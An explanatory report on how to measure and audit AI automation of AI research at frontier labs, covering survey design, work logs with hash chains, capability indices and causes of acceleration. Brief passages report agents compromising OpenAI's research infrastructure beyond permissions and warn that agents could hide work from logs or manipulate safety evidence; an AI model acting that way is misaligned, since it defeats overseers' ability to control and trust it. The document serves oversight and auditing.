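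Estimates of how much additional code increases research output can differ because they make different assumptions about the weight of code and its quality. Suppose, as a simplification, that research output depends on code with a weight of one third and on everything else with a weight of two thirds. If everything else stays the same, eight times as much code gives 8^(1/3) = 2 times the output. If the weight of code is one half, the result is about 2.8 times. But if half of the new code is padding, useful code has grown only fourfold, and the two results fall to about 1.6 and 2. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", so the assumption about quality probably matters a lot.

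The distinction also affects which question to include in a survey. Anthropic's key question in February was about replacing an entry-level researcher. If models did all the engineering, experiments and analysis but people still set the direction, an employee could truthfully answer that the model could not replace a colleague, even if progress had sped up enormously. The survey also covered productivity, and the median answer was a doubling, but Anthropic did not use that answer to estimate how much faster its research had become.

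### A model questionnaire

The questionnaire below is meant to avoid the faults METR found, and would suit a developer that has to decide on both replacement and acceleration. The title is "Survey on the use of AI in research, January 2027", with no mention of a threshold or safety level. The introduction explains that the company will use the answers in its next Risk Report, that an outside body collects them, and that managers will not see who gave which answer.

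1. Which models did you use in the past 30 days, and for about how many hours each?
2. What share of your working time went to choosing ideas, designing experiments, writing code, running experiments, analysing results, and other work? Is your work mainly on capabilities, safety or infrastructure?
3. Suppose engineers spent three months adapting the most capable model you have used to your team's work. How likely is it, from 0 to 100 percent, that it could then do everything an entry-level researcher in your team does?
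4. How likely is it, from 0 to 100 percent, that it could do everything your whole team does, including deciding what to work on?
5. List the last five pieces of work you finished. How long did each take, how long would it have taken without AI, and would you have done it at all?
6. If you had lost access to AI for those 30 days, what percentage of the value of your work would you still have produced?
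7. What delayed your most important project longest: writing code, waiting for computing power, waiting for a training run, review by colleagues, not knowing what to try next, or something else?
8. Describe the most recent task that you gave to a model and then had to do yourself.

Question 5 is about particular pieces of work because people can check those against their calendars and code history. It also separates existing work that AI sped up from extra work that people did only because AI made it easy. The reviewer can test the answer to question 8 by having someone give the same task to the next model.

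The outside body should draw the sample at random from a full list of research staff and publish how many people it invited and how many answered. Nonresponse can distort the result more than sampling error. If 150 people receive the survey, 100 answer, and 5 of those put the chance in question 3 at 50 percent or more, the share among those who answered is 5 percent. If all 50 who did not answer would have agreed with the 5, the share among those invited would be 37 percent. Sending a few reminders would narrow this gap with far less effort than surveying a larger sample.

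The same body should also conduct any follow-up interviews and publish the first answers next to the revised ones. If it has time for only 20 interviews, it should choose respondents at random, whether their answers were high or low.

The company should publish the counts in bands, for example 0 to 1 percent, 1 to 10, 10 to 50, and above 50, and say how many people skipped the question. A median alone can hide a minority that knows something. If 90 employees answer 1 percent and 10 answer 80 percent, the median is 1 percent and the mean is about 9. A reviewer would first want to know whether those 10 are confused or are the people who have used the newest model most, and the hours from question 1 would help answer that.

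The developer could test how well its staff judge their own speed by asking 30 of the respondents to join a small trial the following month. They would predict how long each task would take with the new model and with the old one, and would be randomly assigned one of the two. Comparing their predictions with the measured times would give an error factor for these people and tools, to replace the 1.5 from early 2025.

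## Auditing the records of who did the work

Surveys depend on what staff remember and choose to report. A developer's systems also log tasks, code changes, experiments, approvals and computing use. According to Dominguez (2026), in *The Agent Workforce Kit*, Anthropic studied its own workforce in October 2026 using personnel files, activity data from its agents, calendars, Slack messages and hiring managers' interview scorecards. At least one developer therefore already collects much of what an audit would need. Outsiders usually see only a percentage that the developer has calculated from such records.

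### What the 26 percent counts

The most quoted of these percentages comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026. Anthropic proposed tracking how much AI research AI does, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how the company divides its computing power. On the first measure, it reported that AI did 26 percent of the company's research and development in August with only high-level supervision, up from 1 percent five months earlier.

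The press shortened this to work that Claude "leads", as in Campbell (2026), *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. *What "RSI" means* (Scribner, 2026) gives a second figure, that AI collaborates on 90 percent of the work. The two figures add up to more than 100 percent, so they overlap. On the most natural reading, AI leads 26 percent of the work, helps people with another 64 percent and has no part in the remaining 10 percent.

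A reviewer first has to ask what the 26 percent is a percentage of. It could be a percentage of the tasks on a list, such as the one drawn up by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. That list is modelled on the O*NET database, which economists use to break jobs down into tasks. It has more than sixty research tasks in six categories, and each task is rated from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. A developer could also count individual pieces of work, or the hours they would take a person. Suppose a team finishes 100 pieces of work in a month. AI leads 26 of them, which would each take a person two hours, and people lead the other 74, which take ten hours each. AI then leads 26 percent of the pieces but only 52 of 792 hours, or about 7 percent.

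The reviewer also needs to know who decided that AI had led a task. It could have been the employee who worked on it, a colleague or another model, and many tasks probably fall close to the line between leading and collaborating. If engineers in March approved an agent's plan before it started work, but by August checked only the result, many tasks could have moved from collaborating to leading at once, even though the agents' work had changed little. To test for this, the reviewer could mix tasks from both months, remove the dates and have the same people classify them all.

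Work that leaves no digital trace, such as a conversation in which two researchers drop a project, is easy to leave out. People do most of this work, so omitting it overstates AI's share. Records also include work that was done only because AI made it easy. A reader of the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, objected that "fraction of work done by AIs" is a nearly useless measure because having AI changes what work a company does. Suppose the staff carry on with the same 100 tasks and agents add 35 that nobody would otherwise have attempted. AI then leads 35 of 135 tasks, or 26 percent, although it has taken over none of the old work.

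Even if the 26 percent figure were correct, it would be weak evidence about Anthropic's threshold. If AI had taken over exactly that share of the researchers' former work, they would have time to do 1 / 0.74 ≈ 1.35 times as much. Cotra guessed that doubling AI progress would take a tenfold increase in researchers' labour. AI also helps with the other tasks, so the true gain could be much larger, but the 26 percent figure doesn't show how much larger.

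### Code shares and agent hours

A developer can report a much higher percentage by counting the share of code that AI writes. Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. At Google, AI generates 50 percent of new code, according to a company figure that Chan and colleagues cite.

Anthropic's figures of 80 percent and 26 percent can both be right. A count of code credits Claude with every line it wrote, even if an engineer chose the task, designed the solution and rejected three drafts. Writing code is also only part of research. A 2025 post on the Redwood Research blog guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even when AI wrote 90 percent of the code, because AI makes it easy to generate a lot of very low-value code.

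The share of code attributed to an AI also depends on the counting rules. Suppose engineers write 2,000 lines, and Claude writes 2,000 lines of similar code and 6,000 lines of routine tests. Claude's share is 80 percent with the tests and 50 percent without them. A reviewer should ask how the company counts tests, moved files and lines that a person rewrote, and what share of the code is still in use three months later.

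Anthropic also tracks how often its staff correct, redirect or take over from Claude during a task, which comes closer to showing who led the work. It counts a coding session as successful only if Claude clearly completed the task without needing corrections. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76 percent in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. But a Claude model judged the sessions, so a reviewer should have people judge some of them again.

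*Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, is OpenAI's most detailed disclosure. Its main figure is that OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August. Before June, agents had run for less time in total than people had worked. The median researcher by agent usage was using more than $600 of computing a day at OpenAI's customer prices, and the top tenth more than $7,000. The figures cover most but not all use of coding agents, and "researcher" includes managers and support staff in the research organisation.

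A reviewer should ask for the start and stop times behind any count of agent hours, because an agent can be open without doing anything. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, interactive agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80 percent of delays in Claude sessions come from agents waiting for people, while Dominguez takes the 80 percent to be the share of a session that the agent spends idle. If Dominguez is right and the six hours include waiting, agents were active for only 1.2 hours per employee hour. If the 80 percent refers only to delays, a reviewer would need to know how long the delays lasted to calculate the active time.

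OpenAI also classified its agents' tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, using Epoch AI's six categories. Code for research and infrastructure dominated in January. By August every category had grown, especially technical help and monitoring runs, but high-level planning was still a very small share of the total. This fits OpenAI's account that people still set the priorities, but token counts are a poor measure of planning, because a 200-token recommendation about which experiment gets computing power can matter more than two million tokens of code.

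OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at researchers' tasks, and excluded sessions with an uncertain outcome. If 60 of 100 sessions succeed, 20 fail and 20 are unclear, the success rate without the unclear ones is 75 percent, but the true rate could be anywhere from 60 to 80 percent. OpenAI found that success rates generally rose between January and July, and that people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. A developer that counted all of these tasks as AI-led would report a much higher share of AI-led work than one that counted only those without interventions.

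### Six measures from operations and accounts

Chan and colleagues propose several measures that do not require anyone to decide who led a task. They recommend using the measures together, since none tracks automation perfectly.

The first is how researchers spend their time, which automatic time-tracking software would record. If AI takes over coding, people should spend less time writing code and more time reviewing it or choosing what to do next. Auditors can also use the records to check whether staff had enough time to review the agents' work. Wilmers and colleagues found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. An employee who needs 20 hours for this but spends four on review has read at most a fifth of it. Staff can distort the measure by labelling time as "oversight" when they are only waiting for an agent to finish.

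To measure AI use in high-stakes decisions, the company would survey the people involved each time it sets a research agenda, starts a major training run or deploys a model. These surveys cover the part of research that tests measure worst. A company can make AI's role look small by having a person sign every decision. If a manager accepts 59 of 60 AI recommendations unchanged, each after less than a minute, the model has effectively made most of the decisions. The company should set the list of decisions to be surveyed in advance and record each AI recommendation alongside the manager's final choice.

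A breakdown of computing by purpose shows how much of a company's computing power goes to running models for its own staff, a share that should rise with automation. The categories leave room for judgement, because reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error, also involves running it for long periods. A partial breakdown can also mislead. In the week after OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model in August, computing for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2 percent, but other models took up about 85 percent of the freed computing. A reviewer who saw only the Astra figures would have thought that reinforcement learning research had slowed sharply, when the total computing used for it had barely changed.

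The capital share is spending on computing as a percentage of all spending on AI research. A company that spends $4 billion on computing and $1 billion on staff has a capital share of 80 percent. If it raises its computing budget to $9 billion for a larger training run, the share rises to 90 percent without any further automation. The share also depends on accounting choices. If the staff in the original example also receive $1 billion in stock, counting the stock lowers the share from 80 percent to 67 percent.

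Headcount is easy to check against payroll, and a shrinking research staff would suggest automation. But companies can shrink their headcount on paper by using contractors or changing job titles, and a fast-growing company may automate a great deal and still hire. The kind of people a company hires may therefore be better evidence. According to Dominguez, the junior share of technical hires at Anthropic fell from 27 to 9 percent while agent use expanded. This is consistent with automation of entry-level work, although a company might also want experienced staff for other reasons.

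Permission lists set out what AI systems may do with and without human approval. They are easy to collect, but they show only what a company allows. Agents may leave some permissions unused or go beyond what they are permitted to do. In July, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down a service it used for training. A reviewer should compare the list with the actions in the logs.

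### A minimal log entry

Most of these measures are easier to check if the developer keeps one log of research tasks in a fixed format. The entry below is hypothetical.

| Field | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Description, category and the larger task it belongs to | Compare two ways of filtering training data; running experiments; project 114 |
| Initiator | Who or what started the task, and who set its goal | Started by an agent; goal set by researcher R-207 |
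| Model version | Exact version and the tools it had | Internal snapshot of 3 August, with code and cluster access |
| Human approvals | Who approved what and when, how long they took, and any changes | R-207 approved the launch after 40 seconds, without changes |
| Computing used | Chip-hours for the experiment and tokens for the agent | 96 chip-hours; 3 million tokens |
| Outcome | Finished, failed or abandoned; later use and defects | Finished; the team adopted the result nine days later |

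Linking each subtask to the larger task it came from prevents double counting. Suppose people lead nine tasks and AI leads one, which it splits into 49 subtasks for other agents. AI has led 10 percent of the original tasks, but counting each subtask as a separate task would raise its share to 50 out of 59, or 85 percent.

The software that launches jobs and allocates chips should write the entries, because an agent that reports on its own work could make mistakes or hide something. Anthropic recommends in its policy that once AI can automate research, developers thoroughly consider whether AI systems have manipulated the evidence in their safety analyses. People would still have to add some details, such as who had the idea.

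### What a chain of hashes can prove

A developer controls its own log, so it could change old entries before a reviewer arrives. The hashes that can prove the date of a secret test plan also make such changes detectable if the developer chains them, so that each hash covers both the new entry and the hash before it:

hash of entry *n* = SHA-256(entry *n*, hash of entry *n* − 1)

If someone changes entry 500, its hash changes, so entry 501 and every later entry no longer match the chain. Deleting or reordering entries breaks the chain in the same way.

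This is not enough on its own, because the developer could edit entry 500 and quickly recompute every later hash. The developer therefore has to send the latest hash to an outside timestamping service or a public registry at fixed intervals, such as every night. A rewritten chain would not match the hashes already sent. Edits to entries added since the last hash was sent would still go undetected, so a shorter interval gives better protection. To correct an honest mistake, the developer adds a new entry that refers to the old one.

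A chained log cannot reveal a task that nobody recorded. If an agent runs 1,000 experiments on a cluster that is not connected to the log, the remaining entries still form an unbroken chain. Numbering the entries doesn't help, because the missing experiments never received numbers. The chain also can't show whether an entry was true when it was written. To find either problem, a reviewer has to compare the log with records kept for other purposes.

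### An audit of the share of work that AI leads

The procedure below would let an outside reviewer check a figure like Anthropic's 26 percent.

1. Define the population. It could be every top-level research task that ended in August, including those that failed or that staff abandoned. The definition also has to say what "AI-led" means, for example that a person set the goal but did not intervene before the result.
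2. Reconcile the log with totals from elsewhere. Chip-hours in the log should match the records of the data centres, tokens should match the usage of the model servers, and staff hours should match payroll after subtracting leave and meetings.
3. Draw a random sample after the month's last hash is public. The random number that selects the tasks should come from a source nobody could predict, such as a later lottery draw, so that the developer cannot tidy up the chosen entries.
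4. Have two people classify each task independently, from the log and the underlying messages and code. They should not see the date, the developer's own label or the share that it has reported.
5. Measure how often they agree, and have a panel of experienced researchers examine some of the tasks in more depth, including some on which the two agreed.

The second step can matter more than the size of the sample. Suppose the log covers only 80 percent of the month's tasks, and AI led 26 percent of those. AI's true share is about 21 percent (0.8 × 26) if people led all the missing tasks, and about 41 percent if AI led them all. Small gaps can matter too. If the data centres supplied 10 million chip-hours and the log accounts for 9.9 million, the missing 100,000 are enough for 1,000 experiments of 100 chip-hours each.

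Raw agreement between the classifiers in the fifth step can be misleadingly high because some of it happens by chance. If each classifier labels 26 percent of tasks as AI-led at random, they will agree on about 62 percent of all tasks (0.26² + 0.74²). A standard correction, Cohen's kappa, measures how much of the possible improvement over chance they achieve. If they agree on 90 percent of tasks, kappa is (0.90 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62) ≈ 0.74, which most researchers would consider good but not excellent. Two classifiers can also agree because they make the same mistake, which is more likely if both are versions of one model, so the panel should also review tasks on which the classifiers agree.

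### How classification errors turn 20 percent into 26

Suppose the reviewer samples 400 tasks, and the classifiers label 104 of them, or 26 percent, as AI-led. The margin of error at 95 percent confidence is

1.96 × √(0.26 × 0.74 / 400) ≈ 0.043,

or about 4 points either way. If the classifiers made no mistakes, the true share would probably lie between 22 and 30 percent.

Suppose the auditors classify 90 percent of each kind of task correctly, and AI really led 20 percent of the tasks. A sample of 400 would then contain about 80 AI-led tasks, of which they would recognise 72. They would also mislabel 32 of the 320 tasks that people led, so they would report 104 AI-led tasks, or 26 percent. The errors don't cancel out because people led four times as many tasks as AI did. Sampling 40,000 tasks would shrink the margin of error to less than half a percentage point, but the estimate would still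 be about 26 percent.

A reviewer who knows the classifiers' accuracy *a* can correct the reported share *r*:

true share = (*r* − (1 − *a*)) / (2*a* − 1) = (0.26 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 0.20

The correction also widens the margin of error from 4.3 to 5.4 points, and the labels' accuracy is itself an estimate. If the panel checks 100 tasks and finds 90 correct labels, the accuracy could plausibly be between 83 and 94 percent. The corrected share would then range from 14 to 23 percent, before allowing for sampling error. The panel's time may therefore be better spent checking more labels than enlarging the sample.

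The same arithmetic provides a rough check on Anthropic's figures. A classifier that mislabelled 10 percent of the tasks people led would have reported about 10 percent five months earlier, even if AI had led nothing. Anthropic reported 1 percent, so it can have wrongly credited AI with at most about 1 percent of tasks that month. If it used the same method both times, errors are less likely to explain much of the August figure. They still could, because more tasks are probably borderline now, with an agent doing nearly everything and a person stepping in once, and classifiers most often get these tasks wrong.

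### Staff privacy and trade secrets

Managers could use a log of who approved what, and how quickly, to identify slow employees. Employees who fear this may work around the log, which would make it inaccurate as well as intrusive. Chan and colleagues note that continuous monitoring is feasible for AI agents but neither practical nor socially acceptable for people. A developer can therefore record everything its agents do but limit staff records to items such as approvals and weekly totals of time spent on each activity. It can also replace staff names with codes and give the key to the codes only to the outside reviewer.

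Removing an employee's data from a hash chain would break the chain. The developer can avoid this by keeping the personal details in a separate file and putting only a hash of them in the chain, computed with a secret random number. If the developer later deletes the details and the random number, the chain stays intact but reveals nothing about the employee.

Companies can also study usage without having people read individual conversations. Epoch AI suggests classifying AI companies' internal usage logs by research task, much as Anthropic's Clio system analyzes public use of its models while protecting privacy. Anthropic used a privacy-preserving analysis on about 400,000 coding sessions from about 235,000 people. This method would work for routine statistics, but an auditor would still have to read some of the original records, because otherwise nobody outside the company could tell how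 often the automatic classifier is wrong.

Task descriptions reveal what a company is working on, and the company will want to hide that from competitors. But an auditor can read 400 of them on the company's premises and publish only counts, error rates and the gaps in the log. In its autumn assessment, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on what was redacted. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. An auditor of work records should have at least the same rights. A breakdown of computing use by purpose is more sensitive because it shows how much a company is investing in its next model, so a company could publish percentages and give the totals only to selected recipients.

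### Anthropic's plan to log its development work

The logging that Anthropic ties to its automation threshold could supply much of this evidence. Anthropic aims to have all the logs in one place, a state it calls "eyes on everything". AI would search them for threats and for training that conflicts with the constitution, Anthropic's public statement of how its models should behave.

The July policy describes this as something Anthropic will achieve. Anthropic gives more detail on its planned measures in a separate Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals it calls public goals and not hard commitments. It does promise to publish the status of the logging and any noteworthy findings in its Risk Reports, subject to review by at least one outside party. The last report appeared in August and the policy allows at most six months between reports, so the next is due by February 2027. It will be the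 first since Anthropic declared in November that the threshold had been crossed.

A log designed to catch threats may still be a poor basis for measuring automation. If "critical" covers only changes to major training runs, the log will omit thousands of small experiments, and a share calculated from it will describe an unusual part of the work. The policy also does not mention chained hashes or outside timestamps. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, to monitor figures such as the 26 percent. These evaluators should first request the list of systems that feed the log, so that they can compare it with the list of systems used for research.

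## Testing whether AI progress has sped up, and whether automation is the cause

To find out whether AI progress has sped up, a reviewer has to measure how capable successive models are, because even a perfect log of who did the work would not show this. Outsiders can do part of this measurement without the developer's permission by running released models on their own tests.

### How a capabilities index works

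A single benchmark is a poor measure of the pace of AI progress because models' scores eventually approach the maximum. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent, GPT-4 86.4 percent and GPT-4.1 90.2 percent, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93 percent. GPT-4.1 may therefore be much better than GPT-4 even though its score is only 3.8 points higher.

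A capabilities index combines many benchmarks into one scale. The best known is Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*. As the explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes, it uses item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the tests together. In its simplest form, a model with capability *C* has an expected score on a benchmark with difficulty *D* of

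1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*))),

where α determines how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A computer then searches for the values of *C*, *D* and α that best fit all the known scores. Two models need not have taken the same tests, as long as other models link those tests. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and an α of 0.2. Models at 150, 160 and 170 on the index would score 50, 88 and 98 percent. Small errors in scores near the top therefore change a model's place on the index a lot, since a score of 97 percent corresponds to 167 and 99 percent to 173.

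Anthropic has its own version of the index. According to the companion page *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's index covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few results link the two sets, so the scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's. Todd guesses that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks, and that mathematics has more influence on the top scores in Epoch's. Outsiders cannot recompute Anthropic's index without the internal scores.

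### Estimating algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency rises when developers need less compute to train a model of the same ability. Researchers estimate the gain by comparing models that differ in training compute and release date. Suppose that using ten times as much compute adds 10 points on Epoch's index, and that models trained with the same compute gain 8 points a year. A year of better algorithms then has the same effect as using 10^(8/10), or about 6.3, times as much compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025), the paper behind the index, estimates a similar gain of about sixfold a year.

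The estimate includes everything that raises scores without more computing power, such as better training data or tuning a model to benchmarks. It also depends on how much computing power each model's training used, which outsiders usually have to guess. Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public guesses for Claude models have typically been too high, and that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 releases with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

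Suppose two models released a year apart have the same index score, and outsiders estimate that the first took 10²⁶ operations to train and the second half as many. They would conclude that efficiency had doubled. If the second model actually took a fifth as many operations as the first, efficiency rose fivefold. Outsiders who overestimated both by the same factor would still get the right answer, so the main concern is whether their estimates have become less accurate over time.

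### Pretraining loss

Since November, outsiders have had another measure of progress, pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 and proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on it. He acknowledged that this gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Kaplan responded with Anthropic's loss curve.

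Loss does not measure what a model learns in the second stage of training, reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives Kaplan's examples. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but scored 12 points lower. Each company computes the loss on its own code, so readers can compare only the slopes between companies.

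A developer can also manipulate a model's loss. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a model could be extremely capable without ever using the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly, so its loss would understate its ability.

### Has the trend bent?

AI progress sped up at least once before developers claimed to have automated much research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90 percent acceleration to April 2024. This roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* cautions that progress may have sped up less on tasks with hard-to-verify answers.

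Some measures show AI progress speeding up again in 2026, and others do not. In the table, a ratio of 2 means progress was twice as fast in the later period.

| Measure | Later period | Earlier period | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch's index, best score | From April 2024 | The two years before | 1.9 |
| Anthropic's index, Anthropic's models | From October 2025 | March 2024 to October 2025 | 1.9 |
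| Anthropic's index, all developers' models | From October 2025 | March 2024 to October 2025 | 1.4 |
| METR's time horizons | November 2026 estimate | Models from 2024 and 2025 | About 1 |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | From February 2026 | 2022 to February 2026 | 7.1 |

The figures for Anthropic's index come from METR's autumn assessment. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for Anthropic's models and says METR would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3. Cotra describes the baseline as the previous twelve months, but Bot Mutiny and Mowshowitz start it in March 2024. The ratio falls to 1.4 when other developers are included. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or because its models are less tuned to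 benchmarks than its rivals' models.

Anthropic's published estimates of its research speedup rose during the autumn. In August the company still put the speedup below 2x. According to Mowshowitz, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 then gave a speedup of at least 1.5x, and a later system card for a Haiku model gave about 1.7x.

Time horizons provide evidence against a recent acceleration. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about an earlier METR update, reports that they doubled about every 3.5 months for models from 2024 and 2025. METR's estimate of the doubling time for November 2026 is 3.6 months. METR used new tasks for the later estimate, so the comparison is rough, but it shows no sign that the pace of progress has doubled.

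The sevenfold increase in how fast OpenAI's loss is falling does not by itself show that overall progress has sped up. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. But the earlier rate was low partly because much of the progress in those years came from reinforcement learning. Between GPT-4o and o3, the loss barely moved, from 0.904 to 0.902, while Anthropic's index rose from 127 to 149. If OpenAI has since moved its effort back to pretraining, the loss would fall much faster even if overall progress had not sped up.

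The public results for the November models are also hard to interpret. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the best score on its index had risen about 14 points a year for two years. On 11 November, it gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174, five points above the previous record and above the earlier trend. Six days later, it found that GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched that score.

The result of a simple before-and-after comparison can depend heavily on the dates chosen. If Epoch has not revised its scores from 2025, the best score rose by 20 points in the year to 18 November 2026, compared with 17.6 points in the year before, a ratio of 1.1. If the years end on 9 November instead, the gains are 23.7 and 13.9 points, a ratio of 1.7. The difference comes from Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released on 18 November 2025.

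### How long it takes to detect a doubling

Fitting a line through many models is more reliable than comparing two dates, but it takes time. Suppose an index has been rising by 14 points a year and its pace doubles to 28. If *n* models come out at even intervals over *T* years, and their scores scatter around the line with a standard deviation of *s* points, the standard error of the slope is

(*s* / *T*) × √(12(*n* − 1) / (*n*(*n* + 1))).

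A scatter of 2 points is realistic, because Epoch's confidence interval for Gemini 3 Pro runs from 151.5 to 158.4, which suggests that measurement error alone is about that large. The table shows how often a reviewer would detect the doubling, counting it as detected when the measured slope is at least 1.96 standard errors above 14.

| Models | Period | Standard error, points a year | Slope needed | Chance of detection |
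|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 months | 11.3 | 36 | 24 percent |
| 6 | 6 months | 4.8 | 23 | 83 percent |
| 12 | 12 months | 1.8 | 18 | Over 99 percent |

Detection therefore takes about half a year. In that time, the index rises by 14 points, which used to take a whole year.

This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the reviewer knows the old slope, the scatter and the date of the change. But the reviewer has to estimate all three from the same scores, and a search for the date with the sharpest bend will sometimes find a bend that is due to chance. METR had the same difficulty in its original time-horizon report, which noted that progress might have sped up in 2024 but had only six models to support this. A later update with more models confirmed the speedup.

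Detecting an acceleration is easier than showing that the pace has doubled. After six months, a measured slope of 28, twice the old pace, has an interval from about 19 to 37, or 1.3 to 2.7 times the old pace. Twelve models over a year would narrow the interval to between 1.7 and 2.3 times. If the true pace is exactly double, no amount of data will reliably put the whole interval above 2, so the developer has to decide in advance how sure it must be that the pace has doubled.

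The same arithmetic applies to a developer that wants to declare "not crossed". Three months of scores cannot distinguish an index that is still rising by 14 points a year from one rising by 28, so a developer with only that evidence should report "cannot rule out".

### Models that outsiders cannot test

Public indices date models by their release, which may come months after the developer finished them. Suppose a developer improves its models by a steady 14 points a year but, over one year, shortens the gap between finishing and releasing them from six months to two. The public sees 16 months of progress in those 12 months, a rise of about 19 points, so progress appears to have sped up by a third. If the gap instead grew from two months to six, the public would see only eight months of progress, and the index could fail to show a real acceleration. A reviewer inside the company can avoid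 both errors by dating every model by the end of its training.

Developers never release some of their models. Anthropic's Model 2, for example, was 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on the company's index, a gap that Mowshowitz equates to about a month of progress. But on CoBench, Anthropic's test of research problems, it was more than 12 percentage points ahead. Mowshowitz suspects that Anthropic built Model 2 for a narrower purpose and so did not give it a full set of general skills. If so, a developer could greatly improve the models that do its research without much effect on an index of general capabilities. The reviewer should therefore ask for each internal model's score on research tasks as well as its index score.

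### Separating automation from other causes

The pace of AI progress nearly doubled in 2024 because developers found a better way to train models, apparently without AI doing much of the research. A later acceleration therefore doesn't by itself show that AI caused it. METR thinks that factors other than AI probably also contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

One rival explanation is an increase in the computing power used to train models. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that the large jump to Claude Mythos Preview may have come from a bigger model trained with more compute than usual, in which case the pace would fall back once compute returned to trend. This was speculation, and METR, which saw Anthropic's figures, is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration.

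Companies also use computing power for experiments, however. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that if AI makes researchers faster, their employer has a strong incentive to buy them proportionally more computing power to test their ideas. With that growth counted separately, AI's share of the acceleration falls from METR's 80 percent to below 50. Tadepalli uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which

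software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45.

Suppose hiring raises research labour to 1.25 times its earlier trend, AI multiplies that labour by another 4, and research computing rises to five times its earlier trend. Progress then speeds up by a factor of 5 (5^0.55 × 5^0.45). On a logarithmic scale, AI's labour accounts for 47 percent of the gain, hiring for 8 percent and computing for 45 percent.

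The dispute is over whether to attribute the 45 percent to automation. If the company bought the extra chips because AI had given its researchers more ideas to test, it would not have bought them without AI, and automation's share is 92 percent. If it bought them because investors had given it more money, automation's share is 47 percent. The dates of the chip orders and the reasons stated for them would help settle this. If the company ordered the chips before its agents were useful, it did not order them to test the agents' ideas.

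The answer may not matter much for Anthropic's threshold, which requires only that automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. Most readings would count 47 percent as substantial. The answer matters more for predicting whether the acceleration will continue, because a company can't multiply its computing budget by five every year.

The formula also needs a single number for how much labour AI adds. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a factor of 4 as the point where the company would be equally happy to give up AI and instead have employees who got four hours of work done in every hour, in meetings as well as in coding. According to the post, Anthropic was very unlikely to have reached 4. The definition is clear, but nobody can run the comparison, so the number would still have to be estimated from surveys and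 trials of individual tasks.

A developer could give the reviewer monthly figures for research staff, computing power used for experiments and spending on training data, going back to before AI contributed much. It could add a list of its main efficiency gains, with the size of each, the experiments behind it and who or what proposed the idea. Anthropic has proposed to report how it allocates its computing power. But according to Bot Mutiny, during METR's visit Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided that power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion.

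Experiments could separate some causes more clearly. To isolate the effect of data, the developer could train small models with last year's methods and with this year's, each on both last year's data and this year's. Suppose this year's methods match last year's result with a third of the compute on last year's data, and a sixth on this year's data. The methods then account for a factor of 3 and the new data for a factor of 2.

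To isolate the effect of computing power, the developer could randomly choose some research teams and hold their experiment budgets at last year's level for three months. If those teams found efficiency gains almost as quickly as the others, extra computing power would be a poor explanation for the acceleration. This experiment would be expensive, and teams might share ideas, which would make the effect of computing power look smaller than it is. An outage that left researchers without their AI agents for several weeks would be a cheaper way to test the agents' contribution, but that may be too short to affect the pace of discoveries.

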